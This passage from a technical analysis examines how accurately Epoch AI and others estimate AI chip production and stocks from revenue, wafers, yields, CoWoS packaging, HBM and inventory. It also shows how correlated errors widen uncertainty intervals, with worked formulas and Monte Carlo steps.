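Better evidence was already available in a forecast that the bank Morgan Stanley made in early 2025 from TSMC's packaging allocations. It expected TSMC to make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, or up to 1.4 million if wafers meant for the next model went to Trainium2 instead. In January 2026, You and colleagues wrote that the forecast "now looks like an underestimate". Adding the roughly 300,000 Trainium2s that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 would bring the lower forecast to about 1.4 million, which matches Amazon's number.

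### Were the intervals wide enough?

Amazon's figure was 30 percent below the bottom of the January range. That range was the only measure of uncertainty Epoch AI gave, though it didn't call it a 90% interval. It was surprisingly narrow, given that Epoch AI has said it is least confident about Trainium. Even an interval of Epoch AI's usual width, a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median, would have run from 1.7 to 3.75 million and excluded Amazon's figure.

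After the disclosure, Epoch AI rebuilt the data-centre model and got a median of 1.9 million with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's number falls inside that interval, at about the 9th percentile. But the researchers already knew that number, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate their estimate would have been without it.

The Nvidia comparisons have the same weakness. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI first released its dataset on January 8, 2026, more than two months after Huang's statement. Epoch AI's account of the comparison gives no intervals for the Hopper and Blackwell totals. Both errors are well within the usual factor of 1.5, but estimates for Nvidia should be more accurate than that because they start from reported revenue.

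No TPU count has been disclosed, but a revision shows how much the estimate depends on the product mix. On January 29, 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its estimate to assume that Google moved to newer TPUs sooner and that Broadcom's margins were lower. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but their total computing power rose by 36 percent because the average chip in the estimate was 29 percent more powerful. A 36 percent change would fit inside an uncertainty interval of the usual width. It is unknown whether the revision made the estimate more accurate.

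Judging Epoch AI's 90% intervals would take far more comparisons. Well-calibrated 90% intervals miss the true value one time in ten, so the Trainium2 failure alone proves little. In 20 independent comparisons, such intervals would produce two misses on average, and five or more only about 4 percent of the time. Five misses would therefore be good evidence that Epoch AI's intervals were too narrow.

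The intervals come from simulations that draw prices from a range, so they don't account for ordinary mistakes such as a faulty subtraction. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category in its separate dataset on chip owners. The error had added about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent, to the total.

### What a model loses when it is adjusted to fit

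Another bug made the Nvidia model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than the researchers intended. Fixing it lowered the prices, which pushed the estimate for the H100 and H200 above the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up close to its original value.

This was a sensible way to improve the estimate, because Huang's 4 million is probably more accurate than any analyst's opinion about prices. But the disclosure had helped to set the prices, so it could no longer be used to check them. Given $126 billion of revenue, a price of $31,500 would reproduce 4 million chips exactly, whether or not anyone paid that price. If the revenue figure were a fifth too high, a price that was also a fifth too high would still give 4 million chips and hide the error.

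Revenue and price errors that cancel out for one chip can still distort the estimates for others. Suppose Hopper revenue was really $100 billion, as Huang said, and the price was $25,000 per chip. A model that assumed $126 billion and $31,500 would get the number of Hoppers right, but it would undercount other chips because $26 billion of their revenue had been assigned to Hopper. The Blackwell estimate did come out too low, although Epoch AI considers its revenue split between the two generations well supported and thinks Huang may have rounded his figure.

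The Blackwell comparison is therefore the more informative one. Epoch AI published its 15 percent error and chose not to resolve it, so the gap is still some evidence of the method's accuracy, even though the researchers had seen Nvidia's number. They have also left the original Trainium2 estimate on record. An inspectorate could go further and keep two versions of its model, one fixed before each disclosure to measure its own errors and one updated afterwards to estimate the stock.

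### Nvidia's disclosures in 2026

Nvidia has since made the first step of the method harder. In May 2026 Nvidia (2026) began to divide its data centre revenue by type of customer. That release still included the old split, with $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking, but the August release gave $89.0 billion for the whole division without separating the two. Guessing the split is risky because networking is growing faster than compute. Networking's share of data centre revenue rose from about 13 percent to 20 percent in the year to April 2026. For the quarter ending in October, Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion. If compute made up 75 to 80 percent of that, it came to $81 to $86 billion, and that range alone makes the chip count uncertain by 7 percent.

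The mix of chips is also changing. Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, brought in $20 billion that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), so analysts now need a price for it. Outside forecasts give some help in estimating the mix, such as TrendForce's (2026) April projection that Blackwell's share of Nvidia's high-end shipments would rise from 61 to 71 percent in 2026, but analysts still have to convert shares of shipments into shares of revenue.

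Nvidia's more recent public statements have been too vague to test the model. In March, Huang said that sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips, excluding networking, would probably exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027 (Nellis and Cherney, 2026, *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion*). In May, finance chief Colette Kress said only that customers had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of Blackwells, CIO Dive reported.

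In October 2025 Nvidia expected to have sold 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, or 10 million if each package counts as one chip, for a total of $500 billion. Nvidia clarified that this total includes networking, according to Wccftech. The average is $50,000 per package, or about $40,000 if a fifth of the money goes to networking, which is within Epoch AI's price ranges for both the GB200 and the GB300. If Epoch AI publishes its own sales estimate before Nvidia reports how many it actually sold, the comparison could be Epoch AI's first blind test on Nvidia chips.

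## Estimating chip output from wafers, yields, packaging and memory

Analysts can also estimate chip production from its physical inputs (logic wafers, packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory). This method avoids relying on the private price of a finished chip but requires yields, which manufacturers guard just as closely.

### The formulas

The number of finished chips follows from the number of logic wafers:

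chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Dies per wafer is the number of complete dies that fit on one wafer. A common approximation is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the usable diameter of the wafer and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, so d is 294 mm. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has two dies of about 800 mm² each, and about 62 such dies fit on a wafer.

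Die yield and packaging yield are the shares of dies and of finished packages that work. With a die yield of 60 percent and a packaging yield of 90 percent, 1,000 wafers make about 16,700 B200s. Factories test dies before packaging them, so they can build each two-die chip from two working dies. If they packaged untested dies, both dies would work in only 36 percent of chips (60 percent squared).

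Similar formulas give the packaging wafers and memory that a number of chips requires:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

memory = chips × gigabytes per chip ÷ packaging yield

A CoWoS wafer holds the interposers, the thin wiring layers on which the dies and memory sit. Epoch AI estimates how many fit by adding up the areas of the parts, allowing 11 × 11 mm for each memory stack. An H100 needs at least 1,540 mm² and a B200 about 2,570 mm², so a wafer holds fewer B200s. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package ruins the dies and memory inside it. The 16,700 B200s would need about 3.6 million gigabytes of memory and, if 16 packages fit on a wafer, about 1,160 CoWoS wafers.

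Epoch AI's components dataset starts with Epoch's own estimates of chip sales and uses these formulas to calculate the parts those chips required. Any error in the sales estimates therefore carries over into its figures for Nvidia's wafer use. For an independent count, an analyst has to start from the supply of wafers, packaging or memory and find out how much of it went into AI chips.

### Counting logic wafers from TSMC's revenue

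TSMC reports its wafer revenue by generation of manufacturing process, such as "5 nm" or "3 nm". Hopper and Blackwell dies are made on the 5 nm family and Google's TPUv7 on the 3 nm family. TSMC's total revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $33.10 billion, and 3 nm made up 23 percent of its wafer revenue (TSMC 2025). Epoch AI puts 3 nm revenue at $6.64 billion, which implies total wafer revenue of about $29 billion. Applying the 23 percent to TSMC's total revenue would therefore overcount 3 nm wafers by about 15 percent.

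The number of wafers then depends on the assumed price. At Epoch AI's median estimate of $20,000 per wafer, $6.64 billion buys 332,000 wafers. The same amount buys 391,000 wafers at $17,000 each and 302,000 at $22,000, the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

TSMC's rounding adds a smaller error, since a reported 23 percent could be anything from 22.5 to 23.5. The same rounding matters much more for a new process, whose share is still small. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) gave the share of its new 2 nm process as 3 percent, so the true figure could have been up to a sixth higher or lower.

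Epoch AI compared its estimates for 2025 with SemiAnalysis's counts of 3 nm wafers. The last column of the table shows the average price at which the two would match.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Price that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
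| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's count is higher every time, which suggests that its counts share an error. Epoch AI suspects the cause is its use of a fixed price, because the true average price varies with the mix of customers and process variants. Two of the prices in the last column are above the 95th percentile of Epoch AI's price range, so the range is too low if SemiAnalysis is right.

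The 2025 price looks even less suitable for 2026. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, and 3 nm made up 33 percent of wafer revenue (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, a Korean news report). If wafers brought in the same share of revenue as a year earlier, a price of $20,000 each would imply about 225,000 3 nm wafers a month. But *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the US think tank IFP, cites forecasts that TSMC's 3 nm capacity would reach only 140,000 to 200,000 a month by the end of the year. TSMC may have expanded faster than expected, and *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) predicted that it would run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity, but the simplest explanation is that wafers now cost more than $20,000.

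A larger problem is that most advanced wafers don't become AI chips. In 2025 the four leading US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 10 percent of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, and most of the rest went into products such as phones and PCs. One percent of that year's output was about 38,000 wafers, enough for roughly 640,000 B200s at the yields used above. The total is therefore little help in estimating AI chip output unless TSMC also reveals who bought the wafers.

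Wafer totals should become more useful for estimating AI chip output as AI uses more of the supply. Chiam and colleagues expect AI products, including processors and networking chips for AI servers, to use just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. An error of two percentage points in AI's share changes the estimated number of AI wafers by a fifth when the share is 10 percent, but by only about 2 percent when it is 86 percent. Analysts would still need to know which chips were made from the wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that about 109,000 wafers at 3 nm could make 0.7 million of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPUv7s.

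### Why yield is so uncertain for large dies

The simplest model of die yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

yield = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A die has A × D fatal defects on average, and the formula gives the chance that it has none.

Suppose the defect density is 0.10 per cm², give or take 0.02. An 8 cm² die then has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of 45 percent. At a density of 0.08 the yield rises to 53 percent, and at 0.12 it falls to 38 percent. The number of good dies is therefore uncertain by about 16 percent either way. Taking logarithms shows why:

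ln(yield) = −A × D, so relative error in yield ≈ A × error in D = 8 × 0.02 = 0.16

For a die of 1 cm², about the size of a phone processor, the same uncertainty in density changes the yield by only 2 percent. AI chips are near the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so this uncertainty affects their yield more than that of almost any other product.

Epoch AI assumes a die yield of 40 to 70 percent for the B200, with 60 percent the most likely value. Under the exponential formula, those limits correspond to defect densities of 0.115 and 0.045 per cm², which differ by a factor of 2.6.

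Even an analyst who knew the density would have to choose a model. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. A standard formula for clustered defects is

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2 and the same density of 0.10, the yield of an 8 cm² die is 51 percent instead of 45, so the same wafers make 14 percent more chips.

Both formulas also assume that a single defect makes a die worthless, but designers include spare circuits so that faulty ones can be switched off. The H100's die has 144 blocks of processing cores, but the main server version uses only 132 of them and a slower version uses 114. If half of all defects land in blocks that Nvidia can switch off, the density of fatal defects falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the exponential formula gives a yield of 67 percent. The yield is 57 percent if that share is 30 percent, and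 79 percent if it is 70 percent. Allowing for this makes the chip count less sensitive to the defect density, but the analyst has to guess what share of defects a chip can survive.

Selling partly defective dies as lower-grade chips also complicates the conversion to H100e. Nvidia built the H20 on the same generation of die as the H100 but with far fewer cores switched on, and an H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e. The number of good dies doesn't determine how many became H100s and how many became H20s.

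### Counting packages from CoWoS capacity

Nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging process, goes to AI chips, so it is a more direct measure of AI chip production than wafer capacity. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end figures from industry reports and interpolates linearly between them.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
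| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

The midpoints give an average capacity of about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025, or 645,000 for the year. The low and high ends give 600,000 and 690,000, an error of about 7 percent either way. Assuming that capacity grew in a straight line could cause a larger error. If TSMC had added nothing until July and then caught up by December, the year-end reports would be the same, but the total would have been about 548,000, or 15 percent lower.

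The forecast for 2026 already looks doubtful. Its midpoint implies about 1.02 million wafers, but Nvidia alone has reportedly booked 800,000 to 850,000, which IFP describes as more than half of TSMC's expected output. If Nvidia kept its 2025 share of about 59 percent, TSMC's total would be around 1.4 million. Either Nvidia's share has jumped or TSMC has expanded faster than the forecast.

Capacity figures for TSMC also omit chips that other companies package. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia turned to Amkor, an outside packaging firm, for the H200s it planned to sell to China, and some TPUs and Trainiums use a packaging technology from Intel. IFP reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March 2026. An inspector who relied on TSMC's packaging records might have missed all of these H200s, which matter more than most chips to an account of China's stock.

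Packaging yield varies with the type of CoWoS. The older type, used for Hopper chips and TPUs, has an estimated yield of 95 to 99 percent. For the newer type that Nvidia adopted for Blackwell, Epoch AI's B200 model uses a range of 65 to 95 percent. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of each working chip, with a range of $420 to $1,700. Each package contains about $3,800 of dies and memory, so this implies a yield of about 79 percent, with a range of 69 to 90 percent. Yields improved during 2025, so 79 percent is probably too low for recent production.

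TSMC has said little that would narrow this range. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of the largest printable die and that yields were very good (张 (2026), *台积电法说会*), but he gave no yield figure.

### Counting memory from suppliers' sales

The amount of memory in each AI chip is usually public, which removes one source of error. But the standard H100 has six positions for memory and only five working stacks, so counting six would overstate its memory by a fifth. The sixth position holds a dummy piece of silicon that supports the structure (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*).

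The supply of HBM is harder to establish, because its makers don't consistently report it separately from other memory. Epoch AI estimates the world market from one supplier at a time:

world HBM sales = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's market share

Micron reported nearly $2 billion in revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the last quarter of its 2025 fiscal year. If its market share was 20 percent, world HBM revenue was about $10 billion. A share of 18 percent would make the total $11.1 billion, and 22 percent would make it $9.1 billion. An error of two percentage points matters less for a supplier with a larger share, such as SK Hynix. But SK Hynix's HBM revenue is itself an estimate, based on statements that HBM made up 30 or 40 percent of its sales of DRAM, the broader class of memory chips.

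Epoch AI takes the market shares from a single firm, Counterpoint Research, so a bias in that firm's method would affect every quarter. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025, close to Micron's figures of $18 billion and $35 billion. This is weak confirmation, since Epoch AI checked its estimates against Micron's figures when it built them.

Estimating the number of chips from HBM sales requires a price per gigabyte and a mix of products. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market was $11.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, that is about 750 million gigabytes. Before packaging losses, this is enough for 3.9 million B200s, with 192 gigabytes each, or 2.6 million of the later B300s, with 288 gigabytes each. Varying the price within Epoch AI's range of $14 to $17 changes the estimated number of chips much less than the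 choice of chip does.

Some analysts count memory by capacity, which avoids the need to estimate a price. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, or 4.4 billion gigabytes. Before losses, that would be enough for about 15 million chips with 288 gigabytes each. Counting HBM wafers instead would require an uncertain conversion from wafer area to capacity. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio could approach four with the newest generation. At a ratio of four, the same wafers would hold a quarter less HBM than at three.

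The most useful component to count is usually the scarcest one, because manufacturers have little reason to leave it idle. The scarcest component changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory later in 2025. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered logic wafers the tightest constraint.

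### Chips sold in one quarter use parts from an earlier one

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's logic wafer about 10 weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale. A quarter has 13 weeks, so if sales are steady within the quarter, 10/13 (77 percent) of the wafers for the chips sold were finished in the previous quarter and 3/13 in the same one. For packaging and memory, Epoch AI rounds the split to two-thirds from the previous quarter and one-third from the same one.

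Suppose a new chip sells 200,000 units in the second quarter, 300,000 in the third and 400,000 in the fourth. In the second quarter, TSMC would finish enough wafers for

3/13 × 200,000 + 10/13 × 300,000 = 277,000 chips

and start packaging for

1/3 × 200,000 + 2/3 × 300,000 = 267,000 chips.

An inspector who compared either figure directly with sales would see a surplus of around 70,000 chips, although nobody had hidden any.

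The result also depends on the lag's length. Epoch AI's guide to the dataset gives the logic lag as 12 weeks, and Epoch AI's earlier supply chain analysis used 16. With a 16-week lag, the wafers finished in the second quarter would be enough for 323,000 chips, 17 percent more. Such errors largely cancel out over a full year if production is steady, but AI chip production has grown quickly.

Estimates for the most recent quarter always involve some guesswork, because most of that quarter's wafers and memory go into chips that have not been sold yet. To estimate the parts used for Trainium chips at the end of 2025, Epoch AI had to project Amazon's production for the first quarter of 2026, which it put at 390,000 chips, plus or minus 30 percent.

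Wafers can also sit unfinished at the factory. Patel and colleagues reported in 2023 that Nvidia had ordered many H100 wafers long before it could package them. TSMC stored them almost finished, in a "die bank", and could record the revenue only when it completed them. A count based on revenue would therefore include these wafers months after TSMC had done most of the work. TSMC's published inventory is only a rough indicator of such delays. Its days of inventory rose from 70.5 to 76.5 in the second quarter of 2026, but MacroMicro (2026) attributes the rise to preparations for the 2 nm process.

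### Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold

At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held inventory worth $21.4 billion. Raw materials made up $3.8 billion of this, unfinished products (known as work in process) $8.8 billion and finished goods another $8.8 billion. Epoch AI converts these sums into chips as follows:

chips in inventory = inventory value × share belonging to AI chips ÷ production cost per chip

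Accountants value inventory at cost, so dividing the reported value by a selling price would give far too few chips. Epoch AI puts the production cost of an H200 at $3,480, while Nvidia reportedly offered it to Chinese buyers at about $27,000. A stock of 700,000 H200s would appear in the accounts as about $2.4 billion, and dividing that by the selling price would give about 90,000 chips.

For unfinished products, the result depends heavily on how far along they are. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips make up 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory. At 75 percent, they would account for $6.6 billion of the work in process. For simplicity, this example treats them all as B200s, which cost about $6,400 each to make, but only $900 by the time the logic dies are ready. The $6.6 billion would then represent about 1.4 million chips if 70 percent had reached packaging, as in Epoch AI's main model, or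 1.8 million if 50 percent had, as in its earlier analysis. AMD's inventory is even harder to interpret, because AI chips could account for anywhere from 15 to 70 percent of it.

Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, apparently for Chinese customers once exports were approved. These chips would appear in a count of wafers or packages but not in a count of sales. They are equivalent to more than a third of China's stock, though they count toward it only if they arrive there. If Nvidia sold none of them and also kept the 250,000 it made in early 2026, it had about 950,000 by March.

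Epoch AI guesses that Nvidia completed 45 percent of the H200s in the third quarter of 2025 and the rest in the other three quarters. The timing is hard to infer from sales data. Epoch AI's table marks its fourth-quarter figure of 23,000 H100s and H200s sold as incomplete because it covers only the weeks up to October 26, though IFP cites the figure as a sign of weak demand.

Nvidia's 2025 write-down of H20 inventory was a useful test of the cost method. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion when the United States restricted exports of the chip that April. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave. Those chips have the computing power of about 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

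### An error budget for the B200

The table below applies the wafer formula to one quarter of B200 production. TSMC does not disclose its revenue from B200 wafers, so the first row is an illustrative assumption. The wafer prices and yields come from Epoch AI's ranges, and the range for dies per wafer allows for different layouts. The effect column shows how the count changes when one input moves from its median to its 5th or 95th percentile.

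| Input | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Effect on the count | σ | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue from B200 wafers | $400 million | $500 million | $600 million | −20% / +20% | 12% | 38% |
| Price per wafer | $16,000 | $18,500 | $20,000 | +16% / −8% | 7% | 11% |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 62 | 68 | −3% / +10% | 4% | 4% |
| Die yield | 45.5% | 57.3% | 66.1% | −21% / +15% | 11% | 32% |
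| Packaging yield | 69.7% | 80% | 90.3% | −13% / +13% | 8% | 15% |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 2 | 2 | None | 0 | 0 |

The medians give about 384,000 B200s. If the errors are independent, the total variance is the sum of the squares of the σ column, which gives a total σ of about 20 percent. The 90% interval then runs from roughly 276,000 to 534,000 chips. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate for the second quarter of 2025 was 436,000 B200s, with an interval of 373,000 to 509,000 and a σ of about 9 percent. On these assumptions, the physical method is about half as precise as the revenue-based one.

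Even if TSMC disclosed its exact revenue from B200 wafers, σ would fall only to 16 percent. Disclosing both yields instead would reduce it to about 15 percent. The true uncertainty may be larger than the table shows, because die yield and packaging yield both tend to be low when a product is new. An analyst who overestimates one is then likely to overestimate the other.

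## Combining the errors when they are correlated

The B200 error budget assumed that its inputs were independent, meaning that an analyst who knew the error in one would learn nothing about the errors in the others. Few inputs to a chip account are independent. For example, eight quarterly estimates may use the same price, and if it is wrong, all eight will be wrong in the same direction.

### Three rules for combining errors

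The standard reference is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a general guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. Its rules work with the variance, which is σ squared. When an analyst adds or subtracts independent quantities, their variances add:

σ_total² = σ_A² + σ_B²

Suppose a country makes 500,000 chips, with a σ of 50,000, and imports 700,000, with a σ of 100,000. If the errors are uncorrelated, the total is 1.2 million with a σ of 112,000. Adding the two σs directly would give 150,000, which is right only if the errors are perfectly positively correlated. Subtracting exports or retirements with uncorrelated errors also increases the variance, because those figures are uncertain too.

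When an analyst multiplies or divides independent quantities, the squares of their relative errors add, at least approximately:

(σ_total ÷ total)² ≈ (σ_A ÷ A)² + (σ_B ÷ B)²

If revenue has a σ of 6 percent and price a σ of 8 percent, revenue divided by price has a σ of 10 percent. The approximation is accurate for errors of this size but inaccurate for errors of 50 percent or more.

If the errors are correlated, the sum needs another term:

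σ_total² = σ_A² + σ_B² + 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ runs from −1, when the errors always go in opposite directions, to +1, when they always go in the same direction. The product ρσ_Aσ_B is called the covariance. For a difference, the last term has a minus sign. Products and quotients follow the same pattern with relative errors, so errors in the same direction partly cancel when one quantity is divided by the other. For example, a revenue figure and a price that are both a fifth too high can still give the right number of chips.

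In the B200 budget, die yield had a σ of 11 percent and packaging yield a σ of 8 percent. A correlation of 0.5 between them would add 2 × 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.08 = 0.0088 to a total variance of 0.040. The total σ would rise from 20 to 22 percent, and the 90% interval would widen from 276,000–534,000 chips to about 267,000–553,000. A perfect correlation would raise the total σ only to 24 percent.

### One wrong price in eight quarters

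Correlation between quarters does far more damage. Suppose a country acquires the same number of chips in each of eight quarters, and an analyst estimates each quarter with a σ of 20 percent. If every pair of quarters has the same correlation, the relative σ of the total is

σ_total = σ_quarter × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

where n is the number of quarters. The last column applies the result to a stock of 2 million H100e, about the size of China's at the end of 2025.

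| Correlation between quarters | σ of the total | σ in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 7% | 141,000 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 184,000 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 300,000 |
| 1 (one shared error) | 20% | 400,000 |

The formula applies the covariance rule to every pair of quarters. Eight quarters contribute 8 variances but 56 covariance terms, since each of the 28 pairs counts twice, so even a weak correlation matters. Adding more quarters reduces σ only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.5, σ would still be above 14 percent after a hundred quarters.

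The guide illustrates the same mistake with ten resistors. An engineer calibrates all ten against one standard, which has a σ of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. The combined resistance has a σ of 1 ohm, whereas treating the ten errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm.

It often helps to split each quarter's error into a shared part and a local part:

σ_total² = σ_shared² + σ_local² ÷ n

Nuclear accountants routinely separate shared errors from local ones. In *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017) write each measurement as the true value plus a systematic (shared) error and a random (local) one, because the two behave differently when inspectors add up many measurements. The correlation between quarterly errors is the shared error's fraction of the variance. At a correlation of 0.5, the shared and local σs are both about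 14 percent. Halving the local σ would reduce the σ of the eight-quarter total from 15 percent to 14.4 percent, while halving the shared σ would reduce it to 8.7 percent.

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives A100 sales of 147,645 units in the first quarter of 2022, with a 90% interval of 113,423 to 191,482, or a σ of 16 percent. Its A100 price range, which has a σ of 12 percent, covers all eight quarters of 2022 and 2023. If price is the only error that carries over from quarter to quarter, it makes up about 60 percent of the variance, so ρ is roughly 0.6. The total for eight equal quarters with errors of this size would then have a σ of roughly 13 percent. Treating the quarterly errors as independent would give 6 percent.

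In practice, sales differ from quarter to quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the last of eight quarters contains 24 percent of the total, and independent errors cancel less well because those in the small early quarters are too small to offset those in the late ones. The σ for independent quarters rises from 7.1 to 7.9 percent. At a correlation of 0.5, it rises only from 15.0 to 15.2 percent, because the shared error dominates either way.

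### Errors that go the same way

Any assumption that analysts reuse can make errors positively correlated. Epoch AI's fixed price for 3 nm wafers is a likely example. Epoch's wafer count for all of 2025 was 8 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, about as large as the average quarterly gap. If the quarterly errors had been independent, they would have partly cancelled over the year.

The same assumption can also affect several chips. Epoch AI calculated the GB300's price range by adding a premium of 10 to 20 percent to the GB200's price. The GB200's price has a σ of 7.3 percent, which the premium raises to 7.8 percent for the GB300. The correlation between the two price errors is therefore about 0.94 (7.3 ÷ 7.8). With this correlation, price errors alone would give Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million Blackwells a σ of 7.4 percent. Treating the two prices as independent would give 5.4 percent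 and make the model's 15 percent shortfall against Nvidia's disclosure look more surprising than it was.

Similarly, if Epoch AI has Broadcom's profit margin wrong, it will miscount every generation of Google's TPUs in the same direction. A mistaken defect density would distort the estimated yields of both the B200 and B300, since TSMC makes them on the same family of processes.

Analysts also use each other's work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated how many chips smugglers took into China in 2024. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk then used that figure as the starting point for a 2025 estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) says the CNAS model "strongly inspired" part of its own. The three estimates broadly agree, but a mistake in the CNAS approach could have affected all of them.

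Copying is harder to spot when analysts don't publish their methods. For Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2024, SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein both estimated 450,000 units, the Chinese news site 36Kr reported about 400,000, and the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. The three higher figures could be independent evidence against the lower one, or they could share a source. By the formula, the average of three estimates, each with a σ of 30 percent, has a σ of 17 percent if they are independent and 28 percent if their correlation is 0.8.

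### Errors that cancel

Dividing a known total among several products creates negative correlations between their errors, because giving one product too much leaves too little for the others. Suppose Nvidia earned $10 billion from two generations of chips, and an analyst thinks 60 percent came from Blackwells at $37,500 each and 40 percent from Hoppers at $26,000 each. The σ on the split is 10 percentage points.

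| | Estimate | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwells | 160,000 | 27,000 (17%) |
| Hoppers | 154,000 | 38,000 (25%) |
| Total chips | 314,000 | 12,000 (4%) |

Moving $1 billion from Hopper to Blackwell removes 38,000 chips and adds 27,000, so the total falls by 12,000 (the figures are rounded). In H100e, the total has a σ of about 5 percent. An analyst who treated the two counts as independent would put the σ of the chip total at 15 percent, almost four times the correct value. Ignoring correlations can therefore make an interval too wide as well as too narrow. Epoch AI's TPU model avoids this mistake by rescaling the product shares so that they add up to 100 percent.

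The same thing happens when a company discloses a total but not its timing. Epoch AI divides Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s into roughly 300,000 for 2024, 450,000 for the first half of 2025 and 650,000 for the second half. Each of these figures could be far off without affecting the total. Mistakes about manufacturing delays also mostly move chips from one quarter to the next, which is one reason Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual component estimates than in its quarterly ones.

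### Running a Monte Carlo simulation

With dozens of inputs, some shared and some not, writing out every covariance becomes tedious. A Monte Carlo simulation can do the same job. JCGM's supplement to *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) sets out the general procedure. For a chip account, it would go as follows:

1. Choose a distribution for each input. A price range of $25,000 to $32,000, for example, could become a log-normal distribution with those values as its 5th and 95th percentiles.
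2. Draw each shared factor once, such as the price level or the wafer price, and use that value in every quarter and for every chip it affects.
3. Draw the local factors separately for each quarter, such as the revenue from each product. Rescale any shares so that they add up to 100 percent.
4. Calculate the chips for each quarter, convert them to H100e, and add up the balance to get one possible stock.
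5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and sort the results. With 10,000 runs, which is the number Epoch AI uses for its component estimates, the 500th and 9,500th results mark the ends of the 90% interval.

Suppose the first run draws a price 10 percent above the median. Every quarter then has 9 percent fewer chips, and the local draws move some quarters back up and others further down. The next run might draw a price 4 percent below the median, which raises the chip count in every quarter. If the simulation instead drew a new price for each quarter, the price errors would mostly cancel in the total. In the eight-quarter example with one shared error, the σ of the total would be 7 percent when it should be 20 percent. Epoch AI's smuggling model includes a shared yearly shock to prevent this artificial narrowing.

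The choice of distribution usually matters less than the choice of which errors to treat as shared. Epoch AI's price range for AMD's MI325X is $10,000 to $20,000. If the price is uniformly distributed over that range, σ is 19 percent of the average. If the range is the 90% interval of a log-normal distribution, σ is about 21 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that the price is outside the range. In January 2026, Epoch AI switched its AMD and TPU prices to log-normal distributions and found that its medians and intervals changed only slightly.

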